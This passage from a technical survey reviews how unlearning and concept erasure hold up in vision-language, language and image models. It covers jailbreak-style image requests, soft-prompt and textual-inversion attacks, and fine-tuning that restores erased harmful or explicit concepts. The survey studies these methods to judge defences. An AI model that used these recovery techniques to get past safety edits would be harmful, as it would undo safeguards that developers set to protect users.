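| LLaVA-1.6 | JailBreakV | 40.7% | 1.6% | 20.0% |

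Training on text took about two hours, compared with more than 14 for training on images with text, and it worked better even against the image attacks. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that adding images to the training brings no benefit. Their evidence is too narrow for that conclusion, because their image training used only FigStep, a small collection of pictures that each show a harmful request as written text. They themselves attribute the image training's weaker results to poor coverage.

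*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren et al., 2026) extended the experiment to models that connect images and text differently. InstructBLIP compresses each picture into 32 vectors before passing them to the language model, and IDEFICS feeds image features into cross-attention layers throughout the language model. After unlearning on text, LLaVA-1.5 and both of these models complied with fewer than 5% of FigStep's requests.

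Balaji and colleagues then made 90 new pictures of written requests in 11 styles, including role play and other languages. The same models failed to refuse 58% to 69% of these requests, and Llama Guard judged 16% to 39% of the answers harmful. The true rate probably lies in between, because the first measure counts gibberish as a successful attack, while Llama Guard missed 74% of the unsafe answers that human annotators found in the output of unlearned models. FigStep also consists of pictures of written requests, so changing the style was enough to undo much of the apparent protection.

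LLaVA's internal representations also suggest that the unlearning was shallow. Training on text cut the model's compliance with visual requests from 86% to 1%, but its representations of harmful images hardly changed (a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical). Balaji and colleagues conclude that the training moved the boundary between answering and refusing, which is suppression in this report's terms.

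Transfer from images to text was weaker. After unlearning on images, the share of typed requests that LLaVA failed to refuse fell from 73.6% to 40.3%. For IDEFICS it fell from 100% to 31.9%, and for InstructBLIP from 95.2% to 3.1%. Balaji and colleagues attribute InstructBLIP's larger drop to its narrow 32-vector connection. This is plausible, but they tested only one model of each design. When they edited only the image encoder or the layers that connect it to the language model, typed requests worked as well as before. This was inevitable for LLaVA, because typed text bypasses both.

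They also propose a remedy, CrossInf, which trains only the parts of the language model that most strongly link the two modalities. It lowered Llama Guard's rate for typed requests to LLaVA from 13.9% to 1.4%. The share of requests that LLaVA failed to refuse rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%, a rise they attribute to garbled answers that contain no standard refusal.

### Facts that survive a change of modality

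In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with facts. They chose 250 real people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models recognised from both a name and a photograph. Each question has two versions, which differ only in whether a name or a photograph identifies the subject. They unlearned the facts in one version and tested the model on both, using different photographs for training and testing. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open-weight model, on the facts it should have forgotten.

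| Method | Trained on text, tested on text | Trained on text, tested on images | Trained on images, tested on images | Trained on images, tested on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 74.2% | 52.4% | 66.8% |
| NPO | 49.8% | 71.0% | 45.2% | 62.9% |
| Refusal training | 52.9% | 72.6% | 48.8% | 64.3% |

After NPO on text, the model answered 49.8% of the typed questions correctly. Paraphrasing the questions raised accuracy only to 55.6%, but replacing the name with a photograph, an attack that needs no optimisation, raised it to 71.0%.

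Refusal training, which teaches the model to say things like "I don't know", transferred no better than the other methods. That rules out the simple explanation that refusals transfer and facts don't. More likely, the model can recognise a harmful request as harmful in either modality and apply one general rule to both. But to decline a question about Tokyo Tower, it has to connect the photograph with the particular name it learned to avoid.

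In Liu and colleagues' tests, unlearning on images transferred better than unlearning on text, the opposite of what Balaji and colleagues found for harmful requests. But other benchmarks show that facts can easily survive in text after unlearning on images. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of fictitious people, with separate questions to ask with and without a portrait. UMU-Bench, which has 653 profiles, builds on it with a stronger focus on consistency between modalities. According to *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026), UMU-Bench pairs the questions to reveal knowledge that persists in only one modality.

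Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSE*, used UMU-Bench to compare unlearning methods on LLaVA-1.5. Training with gradient difference on images reduced accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from 88% to 36% when the question came with a portrait, but only from 74% to 70% when it gave the name. Training on both kinds of question lowered these figures to 32% and 28%, but it also reduced accuracy for people the model should have remembered, from 89.6% to 40.1% with portraits and from 70.8% to 33.0% with names.

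Li and colleagues' own method keeps the original weights frozen and adds small corrections to the model's internal states from the point where the answer begins. It reached 14% with portraits and 20% with names, and kept most of the other knowledge. When they checked each fact separately, the model still revealed 20.1% of the facts in at least one modality but only 6.0% in both. The other 14.1% appeared in only one modality, so they would have looked forgotten in a test that used only the other.

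The direction of transfer may depend on how the model learned the fact. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes experiments on models that had learned facts from either images or written descriptions. When a model had learned from images, unlearning on descriptions mostly lowered its accuracy on descriptions and left its accuracy on images almost intact.

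Benchmarks with fictitious people also require fine-tuning the model on those people before unlearning. Chew and colleagues found that knowledge added this way collapses within the first round of unlearning, while knowledge from the original training fades much more slowly. Their benchmark uses 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, and tests each on photographs not used in unlearning.

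On this benchmark, RMU, which scrambles activations at a chosen layer, produced the clearest case of association removal. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with images fell from 88.8% to 2.5%, but its accuracy on text questions fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%. Guessing should score well above 2.5%, so the model was probably failing to give a valid answer when it saw the image. Gradient difference reduced LLaVA's accuracy to 4.3% with images and 0% with text, but it also reduced accuracy on images of concepts the model should have kept, from 72.3% to 48.5%.

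### Deleting one answer at a time

Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, studied a narrower kind of deletion. Their benchmark, UnLOK-VQA, has 500 images, each with a general-knowledge question and its answer. They deleted an answer from LLaVA-1.5 with a small edit to one layer of the language model, then tried to recover it with a different image, a different question or both. In the hardest attacks, an image generator drew a new picture from a description of the original, and a jailbreak prompt preceded the question. An attack succeeded if the right answer was among its 20 candidate answers.

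| Deletion method | Component edited | New image | New question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty response | Language model | 68.2% | 79.3% | 78.9% |
| Fact erasure | Language model | 32.0% | 39.0% | 45.5% |
| Head projection | Language model | 5.8% | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| Head projection | Projector | 40.6% | 40.8% | 57.3% |

The empty response defence trains the model to give a stock reply such as "I don't know", but the answer is easy to recover afterwards. Fact erasure lowers the probability of the right answer. Head projection, the best defence, keeps the answer out of the most likely tokens at several layers, including the last. An adversary who decoded the intermediate layers succeeded 3.6% of the time against head projection, compared with 30.0% against fact erasure. A stronger version of that attack, which looks for tokens whose probability rises and falls sharply between layers,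 succeeded 13.3% of the time against head projection.

Patil and colleagues describe these as image, text and multimodal attacks, but every attack supplies both an image and a question. The results therefore show how well a deletion extends to variations on the original image-question pair, not whether it transfers from one modality to the other. Some recovered answers may also be guesses, since the adversary gets 20 candidate answers and there is no reference model for comparison.

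The choice of component makes a large difference. Editing the projector reduced the probability of the answer to the original question by 95%, but a new image and question still recovered the answer 57.3% of the time, compared with 15.7% after the edit to the language model. This fits the architecture, because editing the projector changes only how the language model receives an image, not the information stored in the language model.

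### Images optimised against the edited model

All these attacks are fairly weak. Liu and colleagues used ordinary photographs, which is enough to show that a fact is still reachable. The low rates in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments are harder to interpret because their image attacks came from fixed collections not adapted to the edited model.

A stronger test would optimise the image vectors as a soft prompt, as Schwinn and colleagues did with text-only models. No published study appears to have done this to an unlearned vision-language model. The attack in *POPS* (2026) comes closest. It recovers nearly as much from an unlearned LLaVA as fine-tuning on the deleted facts does, but it optimises added text and changes the weights. *AUVIC* (2025) trains a small network to generate image perturbations, but uses them to make unlearning more robust.

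Li and colleagues tested perturbed images on 50 facts after applying their own method. The model's answers had an average overlap of 0.13 with the correct ones, compared with 0.23 for adversarial typed prompts. That is encouraging, but an image optimised against the edited model could be a much stronger attack.

Researchers could optimise either the vectors or the pixels. Optimising the vectors would test the language model alone, with the fewest restrictions on the search. Optimising the pixels would be harder, because the image can affect the language model only through the encoder and projector, but the result would be an ordinary image file. An adversary could prepare it on a downloaded copy of the model and upload it to any service that runs the same model.

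## Does recovery show that the knowledge was still there?

The output of a recovery attack shows what the model retained only if the input didn't already contain it. The question "When did Tokyo Tower open?" doesn't contain the date, so a correct answer must come from the model's weights or from a guess. It is harder to tell whether a soft prompt or a learned embedding contains the answer, because an optimiser has adjusted hundreds or thousands of numbers until the model produced the wanted output, and may have encoded the answer in them.

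The same thing can happen with a prompt in plain words. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested language models trained on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models did well on questions about this material when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An optimised embedding could also supply the answer, in a form that nobody can read.

### Reciting answers the model never learned

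Chen and colleagues tested for this in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They trained soft prompts to make language models produce the exact answers from TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors, and counted how many vectors, or soft tokens, each answer required. If 3,000 optimisation steps failed, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. If unlearning had removed the answers, an unlearned model should have needed more soft tokens than a model that still contained them.

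| Model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned, lowest of seven methods | 3.06 | 3.11 |
| Unlearned, highest of seven methods | 3.40 | 3.33 |

The top row matters most because Llama 2 came out before TOFU existed and can't have learned anything about these authors. Even so, about three soft tokens made it output their biographies. (Llama 3 came out later, so its training data might include the benchmark.) With up to 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer.

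Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two models, but this is weak evidence that the models are equally hard to attack. The standard deviations were about as large as the averages. The largest gap on Llama 2, 2.95 against 3.40 soft tokens, had a p-value of 0.509, which implies only about 47 observations per model. With so few observations, any gap below about 1.4 soft tokens would have been statistically insignificant. The result for the model that never saw TOFU doesn't depend on these tests.

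The results for Harry Potter look similar. The published model that had unlearned the books needed between 4.1 and 6.5 soft tokens, depending on the prompt format. Llama 3, which had not unlearned them, needed 5.6.

Chen and colleagues then tried strings of random characters, which no model could have memorised. They drew each character from 94 symbols and used a soft prompt with no question. One soft token produced 150 characters, and ten produced over 400. At each length the attack worked on all five strings, though some needed several restarts.

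They also checked whether the learned vectors alone could show what a model knew. They trained a classifier to distinguish vectors learned on the model trained on TOFU from vectors learned on the model not trained on it. The classifier fitted its training examples but couldn't reliably classify vectors from the unlearned models.

### How much one embedding can hold

A soft token for Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that makes

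$$4{,}096\times16=65{,}536\ \text{bits},\qquad\text{while}\qquad150\times\log_2 94\approx983\ \text{bits}$$

are enough to specify 150 random characters. The string needs only 1.5% of the space.

But a model may not be able to use all that space. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much it can use in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They kept each language model frozen and trained one input vector per passage to make the model reproduce that passage. Llama 3.1 8B, whose embeddings also have 4,096 numbers, could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book or 792 tokens of random words with at least 99% of the tokens correct.

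To separate the vector's contribution from the model's own ability to predict text, they measured

$$C_H=H_{\text{model}}-H_{\text{model + vector}},$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy of the whole passage, or how many bits of surprise it holds for the model. The vector contributed about 4,900 bits for books, 4,800 for fan fiction too recent for the training data, and 4,500 for random words. That is about 7% of the theoretical space, and it hardly depends on the kind of text. If a passage holds less surprise than the vector can remove, the model reproduces it perfectly.

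This probably explains why Chen and colleagues saw so little difference between models. Suppose a TOFU answer takes 120 bits to specify for a model that was never trained on it and 10 bits for one that was. A single vector that can supply thousands of bits will produce the answer from either model. To tell the models apart, a tester would have to limit the attack to between 10 and 120 bits.

### What the optimiser could copy

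An embedding can hold the answer only if the optimiser had some way to find it out. Write $A$ for the answer, $q$ for the question, $o$ for the opening that the optimiser aims for, $\theta$ for the model's weights and $s$ for the soft prompt. If the optimiser uses only $q$, $o$ and $\theta$, then

$$I(A;\,s\mid q,o,\theta)=0.$$

The left-hand side is the number of bits that $s$ reveals about $A$ to someone who already has the question, the opening and the weights. It is zero no matter how many numbers $s$ contains.

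Chen and colleagues trained their soft prompts on the answer itself, so $s$ could contain all of it. *Soft Prompt Threats* instead trained its prompts to produce openings such as "Sure, the answer is", which leave the answer out. Chen and colleagues present their attack as a version of the same technique, but their objection doesn't apply to results obtained with such openings. If the training target includes the answer, a successful attack shows only that the model can be made to write it. If not, a correct answer must come from the weights, from clues in the question or opening, or from luck.

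Luck is a serious problem when researchers check many responses against an answer key, as Schwinn and colleagues did with 100 per question. Picking the right response out of 100 can supply up to $\log_2 100\approx6.6$ bits that the model didn't have. If each independent attempt has probability $p$ of being right, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{100}\le100p.$$

A model that guesses an author's month of birth at random 100 times will almost certainly get it right at least once. If each guess at a name has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, 100 guesses will include the correct name only about 1% of the time, so recovering a name is much better evidence that the knowledge was still there. Schwinn and colleagues didn't test whether pushing a model to answer confidently makes it invent more answers. If it does, an attacked model would make more guesses than an unattacked one,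 and some of them would be right by chance.

Attacks that use ordinary words can raise the same problem. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined an attack by Łucki and colleagues that puts 100 optimised tokens in front of every question. It reached nearly 55% accuracy on about 1,300 multiple-choice biology questions that the model should have been unable to answer. Feng and colleagues estimate that this many correct answers amount to

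$$1{,}300\times\log_2 4\times0.55\approx1{,}430\ \text{bits},$$

and that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. The prefix had room for the answers, but that doesn't mean it contained them. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. The attack also pulls the unlearned model's internal representations towards the original model's, which gives knowledge another way in, but again only through the questions used in the search.

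To show that a prefix can inject knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on the test questions until it overfitted, then optimised a prefix on that model using seven questions. When they gave the prefix to the original Llama, its accuracy on the whole test rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have given the model some of the answers, or it may just have made the model better at multiple-choice questions. Optimising another prefix on the original model would help distinguish these explanations.

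### Photographs as a source of the concept

Textual inversion is closer to Chen and colleagues' attack than to Schwinn and colleagues', because the optimiser is given examples of the target concept. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham and colleagues used 30 pictures for each object and six for each style. The embedding has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each, while naming one of an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 classes takes only about 10 bits.

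A language model can recite random characters because its vocabulary already contains every character, but an image generator has to turn the embedding into shapes and textures, and it may not have the ones it needs. The amount that textual inversion can supply therefore depends on what else the denoiser can draw.

Textual inversion recovered more from Zhang and colleagues' edited text encoders than word searches did. They attribute this to its purpose, which is to represent new objects, including ones that were not in the model's training data. If so, some of the churches and parachutes they counted as recovered may have come largely from the photographs used for the inversion, rather than from knowledge left in the model.

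Pham and colleagues ran two control experiments to test whether the photographs alone are enough. In one, they used textual inversion on the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to learn four film characters. They searched the LAION-5B image collection for training examples and found many near-duplicate pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy and none of Spider-Man 2099. Textual inversion worked significantly worse for the last two. In the other experiment, they trained two small diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and left the digit 0 out of one model's training data. Textual inversion produced worse zeros with that model.

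Both results suggest that textual inversion depends on what the model learned in training. But Pham and colleagues show them only as sample pictures, without recovery rates, and "worse" could include partial success. The film characters also differ in ways other than how often they appear in the training data. The MNIST experiment is better controlled, because the two models differ only in whether they were trained on zeros. But a zero is a simple loop, and a model that can draw a 6 or a 9 already has most of what it needs to draw one.

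Interpreting a result such as the 81.6% recovery of French horns after ESD requires the corresponding rate for a model never trained on images of French horns. If that rate were 5%, then 81.6% would be strong evidence that ESD left the concept in place, but if it were 70%, it would be very weak evidence. Pham and colleagues' controls make a low rate more plausible but don't measure it.

Retraining Stable Diffusion without French horns would be very expensive. A cheaper approximation would be to run textual inversion on the unedited model for objects that didn't exist when its developers collected the training data, with the same classifier threshold and number of pictures as in the attack. These objects may be easier or harder to draw than French horns, so this would give only a rough baseline.

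After erasure by gradient ascent, textual inversion recovered objects in only 0.6% of pictures, so example images alone don't guarantee recovery. But that erasure also damaged unrelated concepts, so textual inversion might work better on an undamaged model that had never learned the object.

### Why inverted latents need a control most

A starting latent can supply far more information than a learned word can. It has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed photograph that the adversary started from. Weng and colleagues included the inverted latent in their benchmark because, they write, it "inherently preserves concept-related information".

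An extreme case shows how little the denoiser may contribute. Suppose a denoiser had learned nothing and predicted zero noise for every input. Each step of DDIM inversion would then only rescale the latent,

$$z_{t+1}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;z_t,$$

and generation would reverse every step exactly. The model would give back any compressed photograph perfectly, whether it showed a church or an object invented yesterday. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence of knowledge.

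The likelihood check in Rusanovsky and colleagues' experiments would catch an inverted latent that was a very faint copy of the photograph, because its score would be close to the 15,060 for a latent of all zeros, far from the usual 23,250. But the check would pass a latent of normal length that still contained most of the picture.

Rusanovsky and colleagues' comparison with ordinary photographs shows whether, in an edited model, images of the erased concept are harder to invert than other images. It doesn't show whether they would be harder to invert in a model that had never learned the concept, since such a model might invert unfamiliar images just as easily.

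Weng and colleagues' defence, which replaces the concept-related parts of the latent with fresh noise, provides an indirect control. It cut recovery rates by roughly half, so many of the recoveries must have depended on information in those parts. The remaining recoveries are better evidence that the model could still draw the object, although the rest of the picture may have helped, and the defence may have missed parts of the object.

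A proper control would invert the same photographs on a model trained without the concept. If no such model is available, a researcher could invert photographs of objects too new to be in the training data and regenerate them with an empty prompt. If the model reproduced those objects as often as the erased ones, the recovery rate would not show whether the erasure had removed the concept.

### Attacking a model that never learned the concept

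Running an attack on a reference model is the most direct way to measure what the attack itself supplies. If the attack recovers more from the unlearned model than from the reference model, the difference is evidence that some knowledge remained. Chen and colleagues included a reference model in their experiment, and the attack worked just as well on it as on the unlearned model.

The attack also has to be run on the reference model, which is retrained without the forget set. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested SimNPO on TOFU, where it scored 0.999 out of 1 on Forget Quality. That measure compares the unlearned model's answers with the reference model's, but only on ordinary questions. A prompt that claimed authority still made the SimNPO model reveal an author's exact birthplace. Across 40 questions and eight groups of attacks, the average success rate was 74.7%.

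That rate is difficult to interpret without running the same attacks on a retrained model. A language model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. TOFU's answers often repeat part of the question, so a retrained model might also pass this threshold often. If it passed 20% of the time, the conclusion would be very different than if it passed 60% of the time.

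Reference models can also help measure unlearning without an attack. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 ways of measuring it on vision-language models, some known to have seen the target facts and others known not to have. A statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a reference model best distinguished the two groups, though compressing the models or retraining them on some of the facts made it less reliable.

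For knowledge from pretraining, *Deep Ignorance* offers rare reference models trained from scratch on filtered data. Attacks on the activations at five layers recovered little from these models, which resisted them about as well as models trained with circuit breakers did. So such attacks don't simply supply the missing knowledge, and when a similar one succeeds against an unlearned model, it has more likely found knowledge that remained.

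Comparison with a single reference model can still mislead. Training involves random choices, and several reference models would show how much recovery rates vary by chance. Chen and colleagues note that retraining without a record can produce the same final model if the record had little influence. A filtered model may also have lost related knowledge that an unlearned model was supposed to keep. The unlearned model might then do better by reasoning from related facts, even if it had lost the target facts.

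### Testing on questions outside the search

When no reference model is available, researchers can train a soft prompt on some forgotten facts and test it on others. The prompt can't contain answers that the optimiser wasn't given, unless they follow from the ones it was given. Schwinn and colleagues took this precaution and also used openings that omit the answer, so their tests on unseen questions are some of the better evidence that an unlearned language model retained facts.

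TOFU's questions are less independent than they look. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions outside the training set, which it should have had no way to answer. They attribute this to accidental patterns in the benchmark, though practice with the question format may also have helped. A soft prompt trained on TOFU could pick up the same patterns, so the test still needs a reference model to measure how much they contribute.

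Textual inversion has no close equivalent, because nobody expects an embedding learned from photographs of churches to make the model draw French horns. Testing the embedding in new scenes, such as a church on a beach, shows that the model isn't just copying backgrounds from the photographs, though the church itself may still come from them.

### Limiting how much the attack can supply

Feng and colleagues propose reporting an "injection budget" for every test, which is the number of bits that an attack could add. This is easy to calculate for word-level attacks. A token from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most about 15 bits, so a prompt of five optimised tokens can supply at most about 75. A five-token prompt for Stable Diffusion 1.4 can supply about 78.

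The adversarial compression ratio uses this limit to test for memorised text:

$$\mathrm{ACR}(M,y)=\frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the text in tokens and $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes model $M$ produce it exactly. If five tokens bring out a passage of 50, most of the passage probably came from the model. According to Feng and colleagues, this measure was unchanged for Harry Potter material after Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning. They recommend it as a strict test, where a high ratio strongly suggests that the information is present and a low one is inconclusive.

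A model can also reach a high ratio without memorisation. For example, it can write out the numbers from 1 to 100 from a very short prompt because the sequence is predictable. Comparing the ratio with a reference model's would correct for this.

Chen and colleagues think word-level attacks may suit unlearning tests better than soft prompts because such attacks are weaker, but doubt that they can make a model produce a specific unlearned passage. Searching over words is slow, and researchers often optimise only for the first few words of a response.

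The conclusion can also depend on how researchers score the answers. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the 100-token attack reached 53.9% on the biology questions when they counted the letter the model chose, but only 26.3% when they scored the text of the answer. So a prefix that helps a model choose the correct letter may not help it produce the fact. For the same reason, a small attack budget is less of a safeguard on a multiple-choice test than it seems, because each answer takes only two bits to encode.

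### Comparing effort across models

Researchers can measure how much effort an attack takes instead of whether it succeeds. Chen and colleagues did this by counting soft tokens, but that measure was too coarse because even one soft token could hold far more information than an answer. The number of optimisation steps or the size of the change to the embeddings might work better, though Schwinn and colleagues left open whether the size of the change is related to a model's robustness.

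Attack success seems to reflect what a model retained. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* found a strong correlation between the two for both attacks it tested, across several datasets and unlearning methods. If the attacks had supplied all the answers, this correlation would have no obvious explanation. But the comparison also covered models of different sizes, and larger models might both retain more and be easier to steer, which could account for part of the correlation.

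If extracting a fact from an unlearned model takes clearly less effort than extracting it from a reference model, some knowledge probably remained. Equal or greater effort is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the edit may instead have made the search harder, as RMU seems to do.

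## When the adversary can also change the weights

Nearly all the tests so far kept the edited model's weights fixed, but an adversary who has downloaded the weights can change them. Optimising an embedding already involves running the model forwards and backwards to compute how each input number should change, and the same backward pass can compute how each weight should change. Anyone equipped for textual inversion or soft prompts can therefore usually fine-tune the model too. An adversary with the weights can also replace an edited text encoder with the original.

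### Why test with fixed weights at all

Low compute is a weaker reason to choose an embedding attack over fine-tuning than it seems. Che and colleagues list 600 forward and 600 backward passes for their embedding attack, but only 1 to 16 of each for their fine-tuning attacks (a few of the listed runs took up to 50 steps). Fine-tuning an image model is also quick. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) restored the erased concept "cassette player" in about four to six minutes on one consumer graphics card. Embedding attacks save memory and storage, since a learned word for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is only 768 numbers.

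The better reason to keep the weights fixed is that the result is easier to interpret. Everything the model draws then comes from the edited weights and one small input. A researcher can estimate how much information that input could hold and try it on other models, as Pham and colleagues did. Fine-tuning can change hundreds of millions of weights and teach the model almost anything in the training pictures. Embedding tests also cover hosted services that let customers submit embeddings but not train the model.

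### Teaching the model the concept again

Liu and Zhang erased ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE, then fine-tuned the edited models in two ways. The first was DreamBooth, a personalisation method that ties a rare word to a few example pictures, like textual inversion, but changes the denoiser's weights. They ran it for 500 steps. The second reversed ESD's loss for about 200 steps, training the model towards

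$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c^*)+\gamma\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right],$$

where $c$ is the erased concept, such as a church, $c^*$ is something broader, such as a building, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object.

| Object | Unedited | ESD | ESD, reversed loss | ESD, DreamBooth | UCE | UCE, reversed loss | UCE, DreamBooth |
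|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.8% | 0.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 2.5% | 99.3% | 81.0% |
| Church | 77.0% | 4.8% | 74.5% | 40.5% | 25.0% | 76.0% | 78.5% |
| Chain saw | 77.3% | 0.0% | 78.3% | 54.3% | 0.0% | 43.0% | 98.5% |
| Golf ball | 93.3% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 33.8% | 68.5% | 90.5% | 15.0% |
| Tench | 68.0% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 29.5% |
| Average of all ten | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

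This shows that an adversary who can change the weights can get pictures of French horns. Liu and Zhang also conclude that the erased concepts were still in the models, which their experiments can't establish. DreamBooth is designed to teach a model new concepts, and chain saws appeared more often after its use than in the unedited model's output, so the example pictures probably contributed a lot. DreamBooth also made golf balls much rarer in the UCE model's output.

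It is also unclear which model supplies the target for the reversed loss. The formula writes the target with the plain $\theta$, while the paper uses $\theta'$ for the erased model elsewhere, so the target may come from the original model. If so, the attack copies the original's predictions into the erased model, and full recovery is unsurprising. But the paper describes the signal as coming from the erased model, which would make the result much stronger evidence. Neither attack has a baseline from a model that never learned the objects.

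The style results have similar gaps. Average CLIP similarity to the painters' styles fell from 0.219 to 0.093 after ESD and returned to 0.217 with the reversed loss. DreamBooth reached 0.97 for Caravaggio, over four times the unedited model's score. That is so far outside the usual range that the scores are probably not comparable.

### Concepts that return on their own

Fine-tuning is much better evidence of whether unlearning removed a concept when the training data leave that concept out. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models that had golf balls erased, using pictures of ten other objects, from golf clubs and tennis balls to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They generated 50 pictures of each object with Stable Diffusion 3 and used a classifier to remove any that contained a golf ball. The models trained on one group of pictures at a time,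 with eight passes through each group.

The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* gives the share of pictures in which a classifier detected the erased concept, before fine-tuning and after all ten groups. SalUn and SPM are two other erasure methods. The unedited model's rate was 98% for both concepts.

| Method | Golf ball | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0% → 54% | 8% → 44% |
| SalUn | 0% → 46% | 15% → 70% |
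| Ablating Concepts | 63% → 96% | 96% → 94% |
| SPM | 29% → 53% | 73% → 75% |
| UCE | 1% → 11% | 31% → 53% |
| MACE | 0% → 15% | not tested |
| Receler | 0% → 4% | 0% → 13% |

Each figure comes from only 100 pictures, and two of the methods had hardly erased Van Gogh's style. But the ESD model's renewed ability to generate golf balls can't have come from the new pictures. A model that had never seen a golf ball might make a fair attempt after training on golf tees and tennis balls, but it probably wouldn't succeed half the time when judged by a classifier trained to tell golf balls from other balls. This is good evidence that ESD had only suppressed the concept.

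UCE and Receler look strong in this test, although learned embeddings brought erased objects back in more than half of the pictures from such models in Weng and colleagues' benchmark. Training on tennis balls does not optimise the model to recover golf balls, so the test can only show whether an erasure is stable under ordinary use. That is useful to a developer whose users will fine-tune the model for their own purposes, but it provides little evidence about whether the erasure would withstand somebody trying to get the concept back.

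*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) had already described this kind of accidental revival in diffusion models. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* offers a possible explanation, based on models that end in a classifier. In these models, many unlearning methods leave the internal features in place and mainly misalign the last layer with them, so a little training could realign the two. A denoiser has no classifier, but its cross-attention layers might become misaligned with the text vectors in a similar way.

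Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) warn in *Roots Beneath the Cut* that concepts can also return after pruning, which removes concepts without training. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) presents a relearning attack for several model architectures.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

A developer can rehearse the adversary's fine-tuning in advance. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, simulate some training steps on the erased concept, then adjust the starting weights so that those steps go badly. Write $L_F$ for the denoiser's loss on pictures of the concept and $L_R$ for its loss on pictures it should still be able to draw. After one simulated step of size $\tau$, the weights are $\theta'=\theta-\tau\nabla L_F(\theta)$. The developer minimises

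$$-L_F(\theta')-\zeta\left[L_R(\theta')-L_R(\theta)\right],$$

where $\zeta$ is a weighting. For small $\tau$ this is approximately

$$-L_F(\theta)+\tau\lVert\nabla L_F(\theta)\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\,\nabla L_F(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L_R(\theta).$$

Shrinking the second term slows relearning because it flattens the slope that fine-tuning would follow. Making the third term negative makes the two slopes oppose each other, so every step towards relearning the erased concept damages the model's ability to draw related things. Gao and colleagues call this effect self-destruction.

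Their only scores for relearning are for explicit content in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unedited model produced it for 97.2% of the test prompts.

| Erasure method | Version | Before fine-tuning | 50 steps | 300 steps | 300 steps on harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | Standard | 6.3% | 19.0% | 34.5% | 14.8% |
| ESD-u | Meta-unlearned | 0.0% | 8.5% | 26.1% | 4.2% |
| ESD, all denoiser weights | Standard | 6.3% | 32.4% | 55.6% | 14.8% |
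| ESD, all denoiser weights | Meta-unlearned | 0.0% | 2.1% | 33.1% | 5.6% |
| RECE | Standard | 4.9% | 16.2% | 22.5% | 7.8% |
| RECE | Meta-unlearned | 4.2% | 7.0% | 13.4% | 5.6% |

The defence works well against accidental revival but only briefly delays deliberate relearning. With ESD applied to all the weights, the meta-unlearned model took 300 steps to relearn as much as the standard one had in 50, a difference of perhaps a few minutes on a good graphics card. The self-destruction also began to reverse. After one step of fine-tuning, one model could no longer draw a recognisable person, but it partly regained the ability within twelve steps.

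Part of the reason is that the approximation describes the slope only near the released weights, and an adversary can keep training beyond that region. Many common optimisers also rescale their steps by the slope's recent size, so a flatter slope may not slow them down. Meta-unlearning does little against attacks on the input either. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 64.8% of the time against RECE and 62.7% against its meta-unlearned version.

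*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses the same problem by removing the part of each fine-tuning update most likely to restore the erased concept. With this restriction, Van Gogh's style stayed erased during training on unrelated data. This is useful for a company that adapts its own models, but an adversary who runs their own training can leave the restriction out.

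### How fast language models relearn

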